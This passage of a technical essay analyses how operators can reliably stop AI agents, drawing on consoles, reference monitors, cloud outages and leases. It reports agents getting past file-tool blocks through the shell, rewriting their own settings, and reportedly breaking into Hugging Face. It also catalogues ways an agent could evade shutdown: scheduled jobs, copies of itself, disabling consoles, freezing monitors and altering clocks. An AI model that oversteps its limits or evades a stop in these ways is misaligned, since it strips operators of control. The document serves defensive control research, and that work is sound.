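To state the conditions more exactly, let A be the set of components the agent can alter and E the set of enforcement points. Integrity means that A and E share no members. Coverage means that every route in the diagram from the agent to an effect passes through a member of E. Mathematicians call such a set a cut. In the diagram above, the gateway is a cut by itself, and so is the operating system. Closure means that E is still a cut after any change the agent can make to the diagram.

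Delivery of a shutdown order can fail even when the enforcement point is sound. An agent with a tool for editing firewall rules could cut off the operator's remote login to the server, by mistake or on purpose, without touching the operating system that would have carried out the order.

There is some experimental evidence on integrity and coverage. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) in closed containers to find out which component enforces each of their limits. In the mode that skips requests for approval, all three could rewrite their own settings files, though the experiment did not show that the programs then adopt the new settings. Codex CLI can also have a second model review the agent's actions, but it stores the reviewer's verdict in a file that the agent can write. An operator shouldn't rely on either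 kind of file to enforce a limit.

Coverage failed in a similarly ordinary way. Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the agent's assigned folder. But the agent also has a shell, which runs arbitrary commands and doesn't apply this check in the mode that skips approval. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the forbidden file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. Network access had the same gap. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the address first, but a shell command could reach an internal machine under all three programs. An agent doesn't have to be hostile to get past such a check, since a model will often try another tool when one is blocked.

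Closure is harder to achieve because an agent may be able to add paths around the enforcement points by scheduling a script, issuing itself a new access key or copying itself to another host. Closure has to hold from the moment the agent starts, because a path the agent created days earlier can still work when the operator orders the shutdown.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes a way to get closure without policing everything an agent creates. A broker issues the credentials for changing a company's cloud infrastructure, and every interface for making those changes rejects credentials from any other source. The agent can still open new routes to the infrastructure, but it can't use them to make changes without the broker's credentials. This works only for systems whose owner can impose the rule. A customer's mail server, for example, will accept an email whether or not the company's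 broker approved it.

### The reference monitor

Computer security researchers worked on much the same problem more than 50 years ago. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defence was a barrier around the whole system, with everyone inside cleared for everything in it. That didn't help against what Anderson called a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control of the operating system. An AI agent is in a similar position because its operator has given it an account and often a way to run programs.

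Anderson's solution was the reference monitor, which checks a table of rights every time a program tries to use data, a device or another program. The report's sample table includes "stop" among the rights that one program may hold over another. The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, must run at every access, and must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

The tamper-proof requirement is the same as integrity. The requirement that it be invoked at every access includes both coverage and closure, because it also applies to programs that users have not yet written. The size limit matches none of the four conditions. It concerns how anyone could know that the other requirements are met, and it is a good reason to prefer a gateway that only passes or blocks traffic to one designed to interpret it.

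One of Anderson's examples of failure resembles the gap in Gemini CLI. A Honeywell computer's hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with this check suspended. The operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

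Anderson allows some programs to be exempt from the check, but those programs then count as part of the security mechanism and have to be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The same rule is useful for an agent. If the company's cloud scheduler can reach the database without going through the gateway, the company should either remove that access or treat the scheduler as an enforcement point, with its own stop order and its own protection from the agent.

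The reference monitor concept doesn't cover how a stop order reaches the system. Anderson assumes that other measures protect communications between users and the system, and says the concept excludes them. This was reasonable for a monitor that checks rights set in advance. A stop order changes those rights suddenly. The operator has to get the change through while the agent is running, and it matters how long other systems keep applying the old rights.

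Li and colleagues used Anderson's three requirements to judge current defences for agents. Rules in a system prompt met none of the requirements, because the model may not follow the rules, other text in the input can override them, and nobody can verify their effect in advance. A sandbox enforced by the host met all three. Li and colleagues add that a check outside the model protects only the paths it covers, so an operator still has to know what those paths are.

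### What a router's console provides

A router's serial console delivers commands over a cable that bypasses the production network, but it provides little else. Its integrity depends on the router's operating system, which an intruder may control.

The console also provides no coverage of its own, because traffic does not pass through its port. Packets keep crossing the forwarding chips while an engineer is logged in, and would even if the console cable were unplugged. The engineer can stop them only by having the operating system shut down the interfaces.

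Network engineers seldom had to think about coverage and closure because all of a wired router's traffic leaves through ports that a technician can count, and the router cannot add ports to itself. Unplugging every network cable certainly stops it from affecting the network. An agent has no such fixed set of exits, so an operator who gives it the equivalent of a console still has to find out which paths the shutdown order must close.

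### Six places to stop one agent

The company with the email agent could stop it at six places. The table covers the case where the operator knows which server the agent runs on and the agent hasn't gained administrator rights there.

| Stopping point | Path of the order | What the path shares with the agent | What may keep running | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness process | Chat window or the harness's own controls | Harness, host, perhaps the chat service | Background processes, scheduled jobs | Seconds, or until a tool call ends |
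| Operating system | Remote login or console | Host, and the gateway if the login is in-band | Jobs started by other services, anything on other machines | Almost none, or a grace period |
| Network gateway | Gateway's management port | The gateway itself | Everything on the host, open connections, jobs elsewhere | Seconds for new connections, sometimes days for open ones |
| Credentials | Login service's administration page | Login service | All processes, and requests that use tokens already issued | Seconds to the lifetime of a token |
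| Model provider | Provider's website, or a proxy in front of the model | Internet connection, account with the provider | Running tool calls, scripts, scheduled jobs | Seconds to tens of minutes |
| Power | Switched outlet or BMC | Electricity supply, perhaps a management switch | Anything on other machines | Seconds |

A stop command in the harness may report success while the process it was meant to stop keeps running. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success and removed the task from the list, but the process kept running. The task's number referred to a wrapper, a small process around the one doing the work. Gemini CLI's numbers also referred to wrappers, and it had no tool for stopping background tasks. Codex CLI did stop the task, by sending Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session. The results were the same in all five runs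 of each program. Li and colleagues have notified the vendors, so later versions may behave differently.

The operating system can do better because it keeps track of which process started which. Linux puts processes into control groups, and a new process joins its parent's group. Most Linux machines manage services with systemd, which kills the whole group by default. It first sends a request to terminate, which a program can use to clean up or, like Firestarter, to save itself. After a set delay, it sends a signal that no program can catch. An administrator can configure systemd to kill only the main process, but the manual advises against this because the other processes may keep running while systemd lists the service as stopped.

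Brauner (2021) proposed a more direct method, which Linux has since adopted. Each control group now has a file named cgroup.kill, and writing "1" to it kills every process in the group and its subgroups without a grace period. This works even while those processes are creating new ones, so an agent cannot escape by starting processes faster than the operator kills them.

Whoever can write to such a file can stop the group. *Documentation/cgroup-v2*, a change to the Linux documentation proposed in April 2026, warns that anyone who owns a similar file, used for freezing a group, can freeze every process in the group, even those they would normally have no permission to signal. An agent that owned this file for its monitor's group could freeze the monitor.

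Control groups also miss some jobs on the same machine. If the agent uses cron, a standard Linux scheduling service, to run a script every hour, cron starts the script outside the agent's group. The operator has to delete the account's scheduled jobs too.

A new rule at the gateway may not cut off connections that are already open. Amazon's cloud has two kinds of filter that differ in this respect. The first, a security group, tracks the connections it has allowed. AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking* explains that changing the group's rules doesn't immediately interrupt these connections, which continue until they time out. The default timeout is 350 seconds of idle time on the newest type of machine and five days on the others, so an agent that sends something every few minutes could keep a connection open indefinitely. The second, a network access control list, doesn't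 track connections, and a rule that blocks traffic there breaks them at once. An emergency procedure should specify which of the two to change.

Security groups also don't filter DNS queries to Amazon's own resolver, so a program can still smuggle data out in the names it looks up. AWS offers a separate firewall for those queries.

Withdrawing credentials takes effect at the services that receive the agent's requests, so it can stop a script on a machine the operator has never heard of, provided that the script uses the agent's credentials. But it can be slow. When an agent signs in, the login service issues a token, a temporary pass that other services accept. Okta, which sells login services, calls its procedure for disabling an agent a kill switch. An administrator has to manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the authorisation server. The agent then cannot obtain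 new tokens, but the tokens it already holds remain valid until they expire, unless the administrator also revokes them.

Even revocation may not take effect everywhere, because many services check a token's signature and expiry date themselves without checking its revocation status with the login service. Okta's kill switch also has no automatic trigger yet, so the company advises customers who need a quick response to set up their own alerts and keep written instructions for the manual steps.

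Access keys can also keep working after they are deleted. Aikido, a security company, found that Google API keys worked for up to 23 minutes after deletion. The delay varied by region, and Google does not plan to fix it, according to CyberInsider. Newer keys for Google's Gemini models stopped working after about a minute, and service account keys, which identify a program instead of a person, after about five seconds. But a program can keep its access for longer than five seconds if it has already used its service account key to obtain short-lived credentials. Deleting the key does not revoke those credentials, according to Google Cloud's *Method* page for deleting service account keys.

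An agent that sends an email every two seconds would send about 690 in 23 minutes, 30 in one minute, and two or three in five seconds. TechTarget recommends that a kill switch work within fractions of a second, and all of these key deletions take much longer.

Cutting the agent off from its model prevents new decisions, but scripts that are already running can continue without the model. MuleSoft's kill switch works at model proxies, the servers that pass agents' requests on to models. MuleSoft says the switch blocks a quarantined agent at every proxy at once and that neighbouring agents refuse the agent's requests too. This should prevent the agent from switching to another proxy. But an agent that found a provider's key in a file could connect to the provider directly, unless the gateway blocked the connection. The operator could delete the key, but some Gemini keys in Aikido's tests were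 slow to stop working after deletion.

Cutting the server's power stops everything running on it at once, including background processes, and prevents cron from starting more jobs. The server then has to stay off, because the harness and the scheduled jobs may start again when it boots.

### A job that outlives its host

Suppose that on Monday someone asks the email agent to remind customers about unpaid invoices. The agent writes a script and sets the cloud scheduler to run it every hour. The script looks up unpaid invoices in the database, sends the reminders and records that it has sent them. On Friday, the operator discovers that customers who have already paid are getting reminders, and cuts the server's power. At the next full hour, the scheduler runs the script again and the customers get another reminder.

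An agent need not be malicious to do this. The agent in the example used the scheduler for its intended purpose. Li and colleagues found scheduled tasks in the documentation of all five agent systems they surveyed, although the feature was only partial or not on by default in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

The job has changed the diagram:

```
harness --> operating system --> gateway +--> email service

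+--> customer database

cloud scheduler +--> email service
                +--> customer database
```

On Monday morning, all of the agent's paths ran through the gateway, so closing it would have stopped the agent. The agent then created a scheduled job through the gateway, which allowed the request. Closing the gateway on Friday would be too late, because the scheduler can now run the job without going through it. The gateway covered the original paths, but the company had not prevented the agent from creating new ones that bypassed it.

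The operator can find out what would have worked by listing the paths and marking which stopping points close each one. The table also includes a cron job the agent might have left on the server.

| Stopping point | Harness's own actions | Job on the server | Job on the cloud scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness process | Yes | No | No |
| Operating system | Yes | Yes, if the operator also deletes the schedule | No |
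| Network gateway | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model provider | Yes, once any running tool call ends | No | No |
| Power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cloud scheduler | No | No | Yes |
| Agent's account | Yes | Yes, if the job uses the account | Yes, if the job uses the account |

If the job on the cloud scheduler has its own key, the operator needs two stopping points to close all three paths, for example the power and the scheduler, or the gateway and the scheduler. The operator can prove that one is not enough by finding two paths with no component in common. One runs from the harness through the operating system and the gateway to the email service, and the other runs from the scheduler to the database. A proof of this kind always exists because of Menger's theorem, a result in graph theory that the smallest number of components that cuts every path equals the largest number of paths that share no component.

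The smallest cut is not always the best one. Shutting down the email service and the database would also be a cut of two, but it would stop everyone else's work as well.

If all the jobs use the agent's own account, one stopping point is enough, because the email service and the database both rely on the login service to authenticate that account. The operator can disable the account and leave everything else running, including the scheduler's jobs for other people. But disabling it may not take full effect until the existing tokens expire.

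The operator should therefore compare the sets by speed as well as size. If the operator gives all the orders at the same time, each path closes when the fastest stopping point on it takes effect, and the stop is complete when the last path closes. With t(e) as the delay at stopping point e, and p as a path, the total delay is

T = max over p of (min over e on p of t(e))

Suppose the power takes five seconds to cut, the scheduler takes a minute to cancel the job, and tokens last an hour. By cutting the power and cancelling the job, the operator closes every path on the diagram in one minute. Disabling the account alone could take an hour. Adding it to the other two doesn't close the known paths any sooner, but it is worthwhile because the diagram may be incomplete. It will eventually stop a job that the operator has overlooked, if that job uses the account.

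TechTarget describes a similar hard stop, which closes the agent's network connections, stops its containers, and revokes its keys. In this example, only revoking the keys could affect the job on the scheduler. If the job had a key that wasn't on the operator's list, it would keep running after the hard stop.

Preventing the problem on Monday would be easier. The company could deny the agent permission to create jobs, or require every job it creates to run under the agent's own account. It could also give each job a permission that expires unless someone renews it. Denying the agent permission to create jobs is simplest, but a person would then have to set up the reminders.

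### Stop controls in 30 agents

Few vendors publish enough for a customer to fill in such a table. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information about 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. It found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) run autonomously but had no documented stop option.

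On some enterprise platforms, the documented controls only let the operator stop all agents or withdraw the whole deployment. MuleSoft argues that operators hesitate to use such a control when they aren't sure anything is wrong, because it also takes healthy agents offline. MuleSoft sells a more selective product, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the argument is plausible. An operator's hesitation can easily add more delay than any of the technical causes above.

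A missing entry in the index doesn't prove that an agent lacks a stop control, because the vendor may explain its controls only to paying customers. Staufer and colleagues used only public information. They gave the companies four weeks to correct it, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

The index also doesn't show that the documented controls work, because the researchers didn't test them. Its entry for Claude Code records that the user can pause or stop the agent at any time. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' later finding that a background process kept running after a reported stop. Interrupting an agent is a different operation from ending the processes it has started, and the index has one field for both.

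The figure of 20 out of 30 therefore counts agents with a documented stop control, and gives little information about delivery, integrity, coverage or closure. To learn more, a customer could ask the vendor what happens to background processes, scheduled jobs and issued tokens after a stop, and how long each can last.

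## Where physical separation fails for software

The third premise of the analogy is that an operator can give an AI agent a separate control path, as a manufacturer gives a router a console port. A router's console port is in the same chassis as everything the router uses to forward traffic, but an agent has no single chassis. Its parts may run on rented machines, on hardware shared with strangers, or at several companies at once, and it can hand work to programs that run elsewhere. Each of these arrangements weakens at least one of the four conditions for a stop that the agent cannot bypass.

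### Consoles without a cable

A company that runs an agent in a public cloud usually rents a virtual machine. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer a serial console for these machines, although it has no physical cable or serial chip. The hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines, imitates the chip. When the operating system inside the virtual machine writes a character to its serial port, the hypervisor picks it up and passes it to the provider's network, and keystrokes travel the same route in reverse.

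Microsoft's *Azure Serial Console for Linux* describes the route an engineer's keystrokes take in Azure, the company's cloud:

1. The engineer signs in to Azure with an account that has sufficient rights over the virtual machine, and with a second factor if the company requires one.
2. The engineer's browser or command-line program connects to a gateway in the same part of the world as the virtual machine, because it cannot reach the physical server directly.
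3. The gateway relays the characters to the virtual serial port.
4. The operating system in the virtual machine displays a login prompt, and the engineer enters the username and password of a local account.

Serial console access to a virtual machine does not depend on the machine's own network settings, but the operating system must have a working configuration for reading from and writing to the serial port. Microsoft's description of this access as independent of the state of the network and the operating system therefore overstates its independence from the operating system.

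The emulated console is about as good as a real one for mistakes made inside the virtual machine. AWS's *Configure access to the EC2 Serial Console* explains that the connection runs outside the customer's private network, so the customer's firewall rules don't apply to it. If an agent cuts off remote logins with a bad firewall rule, the console is still reachable.

The hypervisor also gives the operator a way to stop the machine that most physical servers lack. Microsoft lets engineers force a power cycle from the console, which doesn't depend on software inside the virtual machine. An agent with administrator rights in the virtual machine can discard keystrokes, but it normally can't alter the hypervisor. Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting using the serial console* describes a weaker option, a simulated break signal followed by a command to end processes or restart. The virtual machine's operating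 system carries out that command, so a compromised system could ignore it.

The emulated console therefore does well on integrity but is weaker on delivery. Every order passes through the provider's sign-in system, its gateways and the software that manages its virtual machines, and these can fail while the virtual machines keep running.

On 12 June 2025, a policy change with blank fields spread to every Google Cloud region within seconds and crashed the system that checks each request to Google's services. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Google's customer Ventrata, reprints the incident report. Google then couldn't authorise any requests (ThousandEyes, 2025). Virtual machines that were already running were not directly affected, according to BTW Media. An agent on one of them could probably have kept running, unless it needed Google's other services, while Google rejected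 its operator's requests to stop the machine.

Google's engineers had built an off switch for the faulty code. They found the cause within 10 minutes, but the switch took about 40 minutes to reach every region, and the largest regions took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover. Google's outage status page was also down, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

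An outage a few weeks earlier delayed orders instead of rejecting them. According to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025), a configuration mistake on 19 May created a backlog of virtual machines that could not finish shutting down. In two American regions, the typical time to create, change or delete a virtual machine rose from seconds to minutes, and the slowest orders took hours instead of minutes. Running machines were unaffected. An operator who had tested this stop in April would have measured a delay of a few seconds.

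The other places to stop an agent in a cloud depend on similar systems. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that management operations failed intermittently for almost six hours on 30 September and 1 October 2026. The fault affected Azure's firewalls, its VPN gateways and Bastion, a service for logging in to virtual machines, in more than 30 regions. An operator who planned to stop an agent at the firewall, with a remote login as the backup, could have been unable to use either.

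Sometimes an outage affects only the management website. On 9 October 2025, Microsoft told some customers that they might not be able to reach the Azure portal but could still manage their machines through programs (notice reproduced in Missouri S&T's *Azure services degraded*, 2025). An engineer who had already installed the command-line tool could have stopped an agent that day even if the portal was unreachable. The tool is a weaker safeguard in a wider outage. On 29 October, an outage that took Microsoft over eight hours to fix affected access management as well as the portal (The Stack, 2025).

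Operators also have to prepare these consoles in advance. Amazon and Google both keep interactive access off by default. On a Linux machine, Amazon's console is of little use for repairs until someone has set a local password, which AWS tells customers to do over another connection. An engineer who first tries the console after every other connection has failed may therefore be unable to use it. Amazon also disconnects active sessions during maintenance, according to AWS's *Connect to the EC2 Serial Console*.

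### Shared hosts

An operator who rents a virtual machine has no switched outlet. The provider has one, but a physical server may run virtual machines for many customers, and cutting its power would stop them all. In practice the operator can't order a power cut, and so lacks the only endpoint that an agent's software cannot touch. The substitute is a forced power-off through the hypervisor, which depends on the provider's software.

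The servers that run large models have the same problem on a bigger scale. In a reference design by NVIDIA (2025), each rack holds four servers with eight GPUs each. The design is for a single organisation with many users, so switching off a rack to stop one agent could halt other users' work across all 32 GPUs.

Power cuts can also take a long time to recover from. On 7 February 2026, an unexpected power interruption at a single data centre made many Azure devices in the western United States unreachable. Customers were affected from 07:58 that day to 04:24 the next, more than 20 hours, according to the preliminary report in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). One server is much easier to restart than a data centre, but someone deciding whether to cut the power may still hesitate because of the other users.

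An organisation can avoid most of this by giving risky agents a server of their own. Some cloud providers rent out whole servers, so no other customers share the machine, but the renter still can't physically unplug it.

### Agents split between companies

HubSpot, which sells software for managing customers, lets businesses build agents from templates under the name Breeze. These agents use only OpenAI's models, HubSpot runs the harness, and the business decides which of its records they may use. Staufer and colleagues observe that neither the platform nor the business fully controls or can see what the other contributes. The three companies could each stop something different:

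| Company | Part it controls | What it could stop | What might continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model | New decisions | Tool calls already under way |
| HubSpot | Harness | The run, and later runs | Work already handed to other services |
| The business | Settings and records | Access to its own records | The run itself, and effects elsewhere |

Coverage suffers here because no company has an enforcement point on every path. OpenAI could stop the agent from making decisions, but it may see only requests from HubSpot, without knowing which customer's agent each one came from. If so, it could act quickly only by stopping every Breeze agent at once.

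Most agents are split in a similar way. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 agents and found that nearly all depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, while most of the companies selling the agents don't develop their own models. Nine let the user choose between model providers. If a harness can switch to a second provider on its own, the operator has to block both.

Blocking the model may only pause the agent. Microsoft advises customers to retry failed requests at growing intervals, which is sensible during an outage such as the one on 29 September 2026, when requests to OpenAI models in Azure's Swedish region failed intermittently for nearly six hours. A harness that follows this advice may treat a deliberate block as another outage and keep retrying. The agent then resumes when someone restores access to the model, perhaps for a different agent. The operator therefore has to stop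 the harness before lifting the block.

No one can unplug the model either. Depending on the option a customer chooses, Azure may send requests to OpenAI models in several regions, so consecutive decisions by one agent can come from machines in different countries. This illustrates a remark in Axios that the most capable systems have no single plug.

### Work that outlives the process

An agent can break closure in several ways. One is to pass its work to something that can run without the agent, as the email agent did when it gave a script to a cloud scheduler.

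Some agents don't run continuously. Staufer and colleagues list six, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and n8n, that can start without human involvement when an event occurs, such as a new email or a change in a database. Between events there may be no process for an operator to kill, and the next event will start a new run. To prevent this, the operator has to remove the trigger, which is a setting on the platform.

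Sub-agents make an agent harder to stop. If an agent starts three sub-agents on separate machines, and each of those starts three more, there are 13 agents in all, and killing the first leaves 12 running. Killing the rest one by one may also fail if the agents above them replace any that disappear. It is better to withdraw the permission to start new agents before killing any, and then work down from the top.

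Withdrawing a permission doesn't help if nothing checks it again. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance warns about agents that check their permissions once, at startup, and then rely on the stored result. In its hypothetical example, an attacker exploits a support agent this way, but the same flaw would let a sub-agent keep working after its operator had revoked its rights. Checking permissions at every request fixes this, but it is somewhat slower and depends constantly on the system that answers the checks. Google's outage in June 2025 shows how much can depend on such a system.

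The agent may also have sent requests to agents at other companies. Six of the 30 agents in the index support Agent2Agent, a protocol for such requests. Once another company's agent has accepted a task, only that company can stop the task, and it may not know that anything is wrong.

Finally, messages that an agent has queued can be delivered after it is shut down. In August 2026, fibre maintenance went wrong at Google's data centres in Oregon and disrupted both customers' programs and the commands for managing them. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026) notes that several services, including Pub/Sub, which carries messages between programs, still had to work through a backlog after the network recovered. If an agent queued 500 customer emails just before such an outage and its operator deleted the agent during it, a mail program reading from the queue would send the emails as soon as the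 service recovered. An operator should therefore know which queues an agent writes to and how to empty them.

### Copies

An agent can be copied without moving the model. The copy needs only the harness, the session history and a credential for the model provider, all of which fit on an ordinary computer. Seven of the 30 agents in the index have an open-source framework or harness, so much of the software needed to copy them is free to download.

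Most copies probably have innocent origins. A developer starts a second instance to test a change and forgets it, or a platform adds machines during a busy hour. Azure has groups of identical virtual machines for handling busy periods, but an engineer has to open each machine in the group separately to use its serial console. Stopping 200 machines this way would be far too slow, though it works for repairing one.

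A stop command reaches only the copies on the operator's list. If each of 100 copies independently has a 99% chance of being on the list, the chance that the list is complete is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In practice, omissions tend to cluster, because an operator who forgets a cloud account misses every copy in it. Clustering makes a complete list more likely than 37%, but an incomplete one could be missing dozens of copies.

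With most agents, a website owner who notices a runaway copy would have trouble finding out whom to contact. Only seven of the 30 agents published stable identifying details that let a website check where a request came from, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

However, if the copies all use the same model provider, the provider can cut them all off at once, including any that nobody has listed. To do this, it must recognise them, which is easy if they share one API key and hard if they have found others. An agent that uses an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run, may have no provider to cut it off.

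If the agent is still making copies of itself, the operator should withdraw its permission to create machines before deleting any copies. Otherwise, if the agent creates two machines a minute and the operator deletes one, the operator never catches up.

### Agents with administrative access

An agent that manages a cloud account or a network may legitimately need the permissions that the operator's emergency access depends on. In Amazon's cloud, a user with the right permission can disable the serial console for a whole account in one region with a single command. In Google's, changing one value in a virtual machine's settings disables the console for that machine, even if the rest of the project allows it.

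The agent could disable the serial console while following instructions. Tenable's *Ensure 'Enable Connecting to Serial Ports' Is Not Enabled for VM Instance*, a security check for Google's cloud, recommends turning the interactive console off because anyone who has the right key and knows a few identifying details can connect to it. The advice is reasonable in isolation, but an agent asked to bring a company's account into line with such checks would remove the operator's emergency access and correctly report that it had completed the task.

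The joint guidance describes a hypothetical agent that is told to maximise uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts. A shutdown also reduces uptime, so an agent with that goal and control over the management network would have a reason and the means to block it. The guidance advises organisations never to give agents broad access and to use them only for low-risk tasks, and running the network that carries shutdown commands is hard to describe as low-risk.

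Physically separate networks offer less protection when administrators manage them from one place, as they increasingly do. Cisco sells a family of switches for AI data centres that can be used for both the production and out-of-band networks, and a dashboard for managing networks built from them. If a company manages both networks through that dashboard, an agent with the dashboard's credentials could change the out-of-band network without being physically connected to it. This would break delivery, and also integrity if the agent can reconfigure the power units.

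A company can put some settings beyond the agent's reach. AWS lets an organisation's management account fix the console setting by policy, and then nobody inside an individual account can change it, whatever their permissions there. An agent confined to one account could then administer nearly everything in it without being able to turn off the console. As a general rule, the operator should list every permission that could disable part of the control channel and deny them all to the agent. If the agent needs one of them for its job, the operator needs a second channel that the permission does not affect.

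### Where a physical path still exists

The companies that own AI data centres do have hardware to attach a control path to, and they already build such a path. NVIDIA's reference design, made up of units of 72 servers with 576 GPUs, includes an out-of-band network with much slower switches than the networks for computing and storage. It connects the BMCs of all the servers, along with other equipment that, according to NVIDIA, "should be physically isolated from users". It also reaches the power units in the racks, so an administrator can control a server without using its operating system.

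The separation is less complete further from the servers. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* explains that the out-of-band network joins each unit's central switches as a VXLAN, a virtual network that wraps its packets inside those of another network, and describes the separation as logical. Management traffic therefore has a dedicated cable and a dedicated first switch for each server, but shares equipment with ordinary traffic beyond that switch. This design ranks in the middle of DISA's classification and doesn't meet CISA's call for physical separation.

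In an example configuration in NVIDIA's *Network Deployment*, administrators reach the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) through the switches of the in-band management network. If those switches fail, administrators lose access to the BMCs behind them. NVIDIA recommends an additional link to the customer's own out-of-band network, and an operator who plans to rely on the BMCs in an emergency should treat that link as compulsory. The BMCs and the rack power units also share the out-of-band network, so one fault there could stop the operator from cutting the power through either.

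Servers with NVIDIA's BlueField network cards can have a further gap, because these cards contain their own processor, which can share the card's management port with the card's BMC. NVIDIA's *OOB Network 3-Port Switch Control* describes a setting that reserves the port for the BMC. With that setting, software that took over the card's processor could not directly reach the management network through that port.

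Out-of-band access helps the owner of the data centre. A business that rents a virtual machine there, or pays to query a model running there, has no access to the BMCs and must ask the owner to act. Even after the model's servers stop, the harness, scheduled jobs and queued messages remain on whatever machines hold them.

A small operator with its own computer can come closer to the original console. Pulling the plug on Summer Yue's Mac mini would have stopped the agent from deleting any more emails, because it was sending its commands to the mail service from that machine. The stop is complete if a few things are true of the agent's setup:

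- The harness and every tool run on one machine that does nothing else.
- The machine has no battery and no automatic standby.
- The agent has no permission to create jobs, accounts or keys on other systems.
- The machine stays off until someone has inspected its disk.

Under these conditions the third premise holds, and the operator can check it by looking at the machine and a short list of permissions. The model can run elsewhere, since it can't act without the harness. If the machine has no wireless connection, a second switch that disconnects only the network cable would let the operator isolate the agent and inspect it before cutting the power. However, the agent can't schedule work in the cloud or share tasks with other agents. This matters little for sorting one person's email, but it would rule out many of the uses companies buy agents for.

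### Whether logical separation is enough

Most operators will have to rely on logical separation, in which software keeps the control channel apart from the agent. This is easiest to justify when the threat is an ordinary fault, because emulated consoles still work after the mistakes that most often lock engineers out, such as a wrong firewall rule or a broken login service on the machine.

These outages were also fairly short. Google's central US region, which both the May and June 2025 incidents affected, had problems for at most about 11 hours 22 minutes in total. An emergency at a random moment in 2025 would have had roughly a 1 in 770 chance of falling within one of them, and in May most orders would still have gone through eventually. Other incidents would raise that chance, but many companies accept worse odds from their own equipment. An operator could reduce the risk further by keeping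 a second way to stop the agent, such as a key for its model provider that the operator can revoke without using the cloud.

An agent doesn't choose at random when to act, and every part of a logical separation is software it may be able to attack. Axios reports that METR, a research nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Without a human attacker, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

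This reply is correct, but it also applies to many physical designs. A BMC runs firmware with known flaws, and NVIDIA's separate network depends on the configuration of shared switches. Designs differ in how many pieces of software an agent would have to defeat, and how hard each one is to defeat. For an agent in a rented virtual machine, breaking the hypervisor is probably much harder than finding an administrator's password in a file. An operator with limited time should therefore start with credentials. The stop order should come from an account the agent has never had access to, and a policy set above the agent's own account should protect the settings the order depends on.

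For an agent with narrow permissions, those measures are probably enough against faults and most planted instructions. They are not enough for an agent that administers the cloud account or is good at finding flaws in the software around it. The operator of such an agent should run it on dedicated hardware that someone in the building can unplug.

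## Stopping by command and stopping by expiry

A serial console delivers commands, so if the cable, the console server or the login fails, the router keeps running. Most ways of stopping an agent also leave it running if the command doesn't get through. During Google's outage in June 2025, virtual machines kept running while Google rejected their owners' requests to stop them. A second path makes such a failure rarer, but the agent still keeps running if both paths fail.

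In the opposite design, the operator grants the agent a lease, a permission to run that expires unless renewed. To stop the agent, the operator stops renewing the lease, so no message has to get through. A broken control channel also stops the agent, once the current lease expires. An agent that resists shutdown therefore gains nothing by cutting the operator off. To keep running, it would have to forge renewals or behave well enough to keep receiving them.

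The price is that faults in the channel stop healthy agents too, and so can anyone who manages to block the renewals.

### Watchdogs, dead-man's controls and short-lived credentials

A hardware watchdog timer is a counter on a circuit board that resets the processor when it reaches zero. Software normally restarts the count every few seconds, but if it freezes, the count runs out and the machine reboots without anyone having to notice the fault. The device is renewing its own lease, and the renewals show only that the software is running. An agent that was deleting the wrong emails would still restart the count on time. To serve as a shutdown channel, the timer would have to accept renewals only from the operator and leave the machine off instead of rebooting it.

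A dead-man's control requires a person to keep renewing it. A train driver has to keep a pedal pressed, and releasing it applies the brakes. A heavy bag on the pedal defeats the control, and a script that renews an agent's lease every minute defeats the lease in much the same way. The script is still useful if it checks something before each renewal, such as whether the agent's monitor is working and whether anyone has raised an alarm. Nobody will want to click a button every minute, but a person could reasonably renew the script's permission to run once a day.

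Short-lived credentials move enforcement of the time limit to the services the agent uses. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that last about five minutes before agents must refresh them. Expiry also works at services that never check for revocation.

Delegation can lengthen the delay. Suppose an agent issues five-minute tokens to a sub-agent, which issues its own to a third agent. If each agent can issue a full five minutes just before its own token runs out, the third may keep working for 15 minutes after the operator cuts off the first. A rule that no token may outlast the one it came from limits this to five minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance recommends expiry timers on delegation but doesn't suggest a length. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) ties sub-agents'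 credentials to regular signals from the parent agent, so the credentials lapse when the signals stop.

Expiry can be quite precise. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across clouds and devices, tested five-second leases on routes, the entries programs use to find a service. Routes renewed every two seconds stayed available in all 240 checks. Routes that weren't renewed were gone within 5.0 to 5.3 seconds of registration. The test covered only the entries, so a program that had already found the service might have kept using it.

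### Who has to enforce the expiry

A lease works only if the agent cannot alter the mechanism that enforces it. A harness that checks its own lease between tool calls has the same weakness as one that checks a stop flag, because it may hang before the next check. The clock needs protection too. If the lease expires at a set time of day, an agent with administrator rights on the host can postpone expiry by turning back the host's clock.

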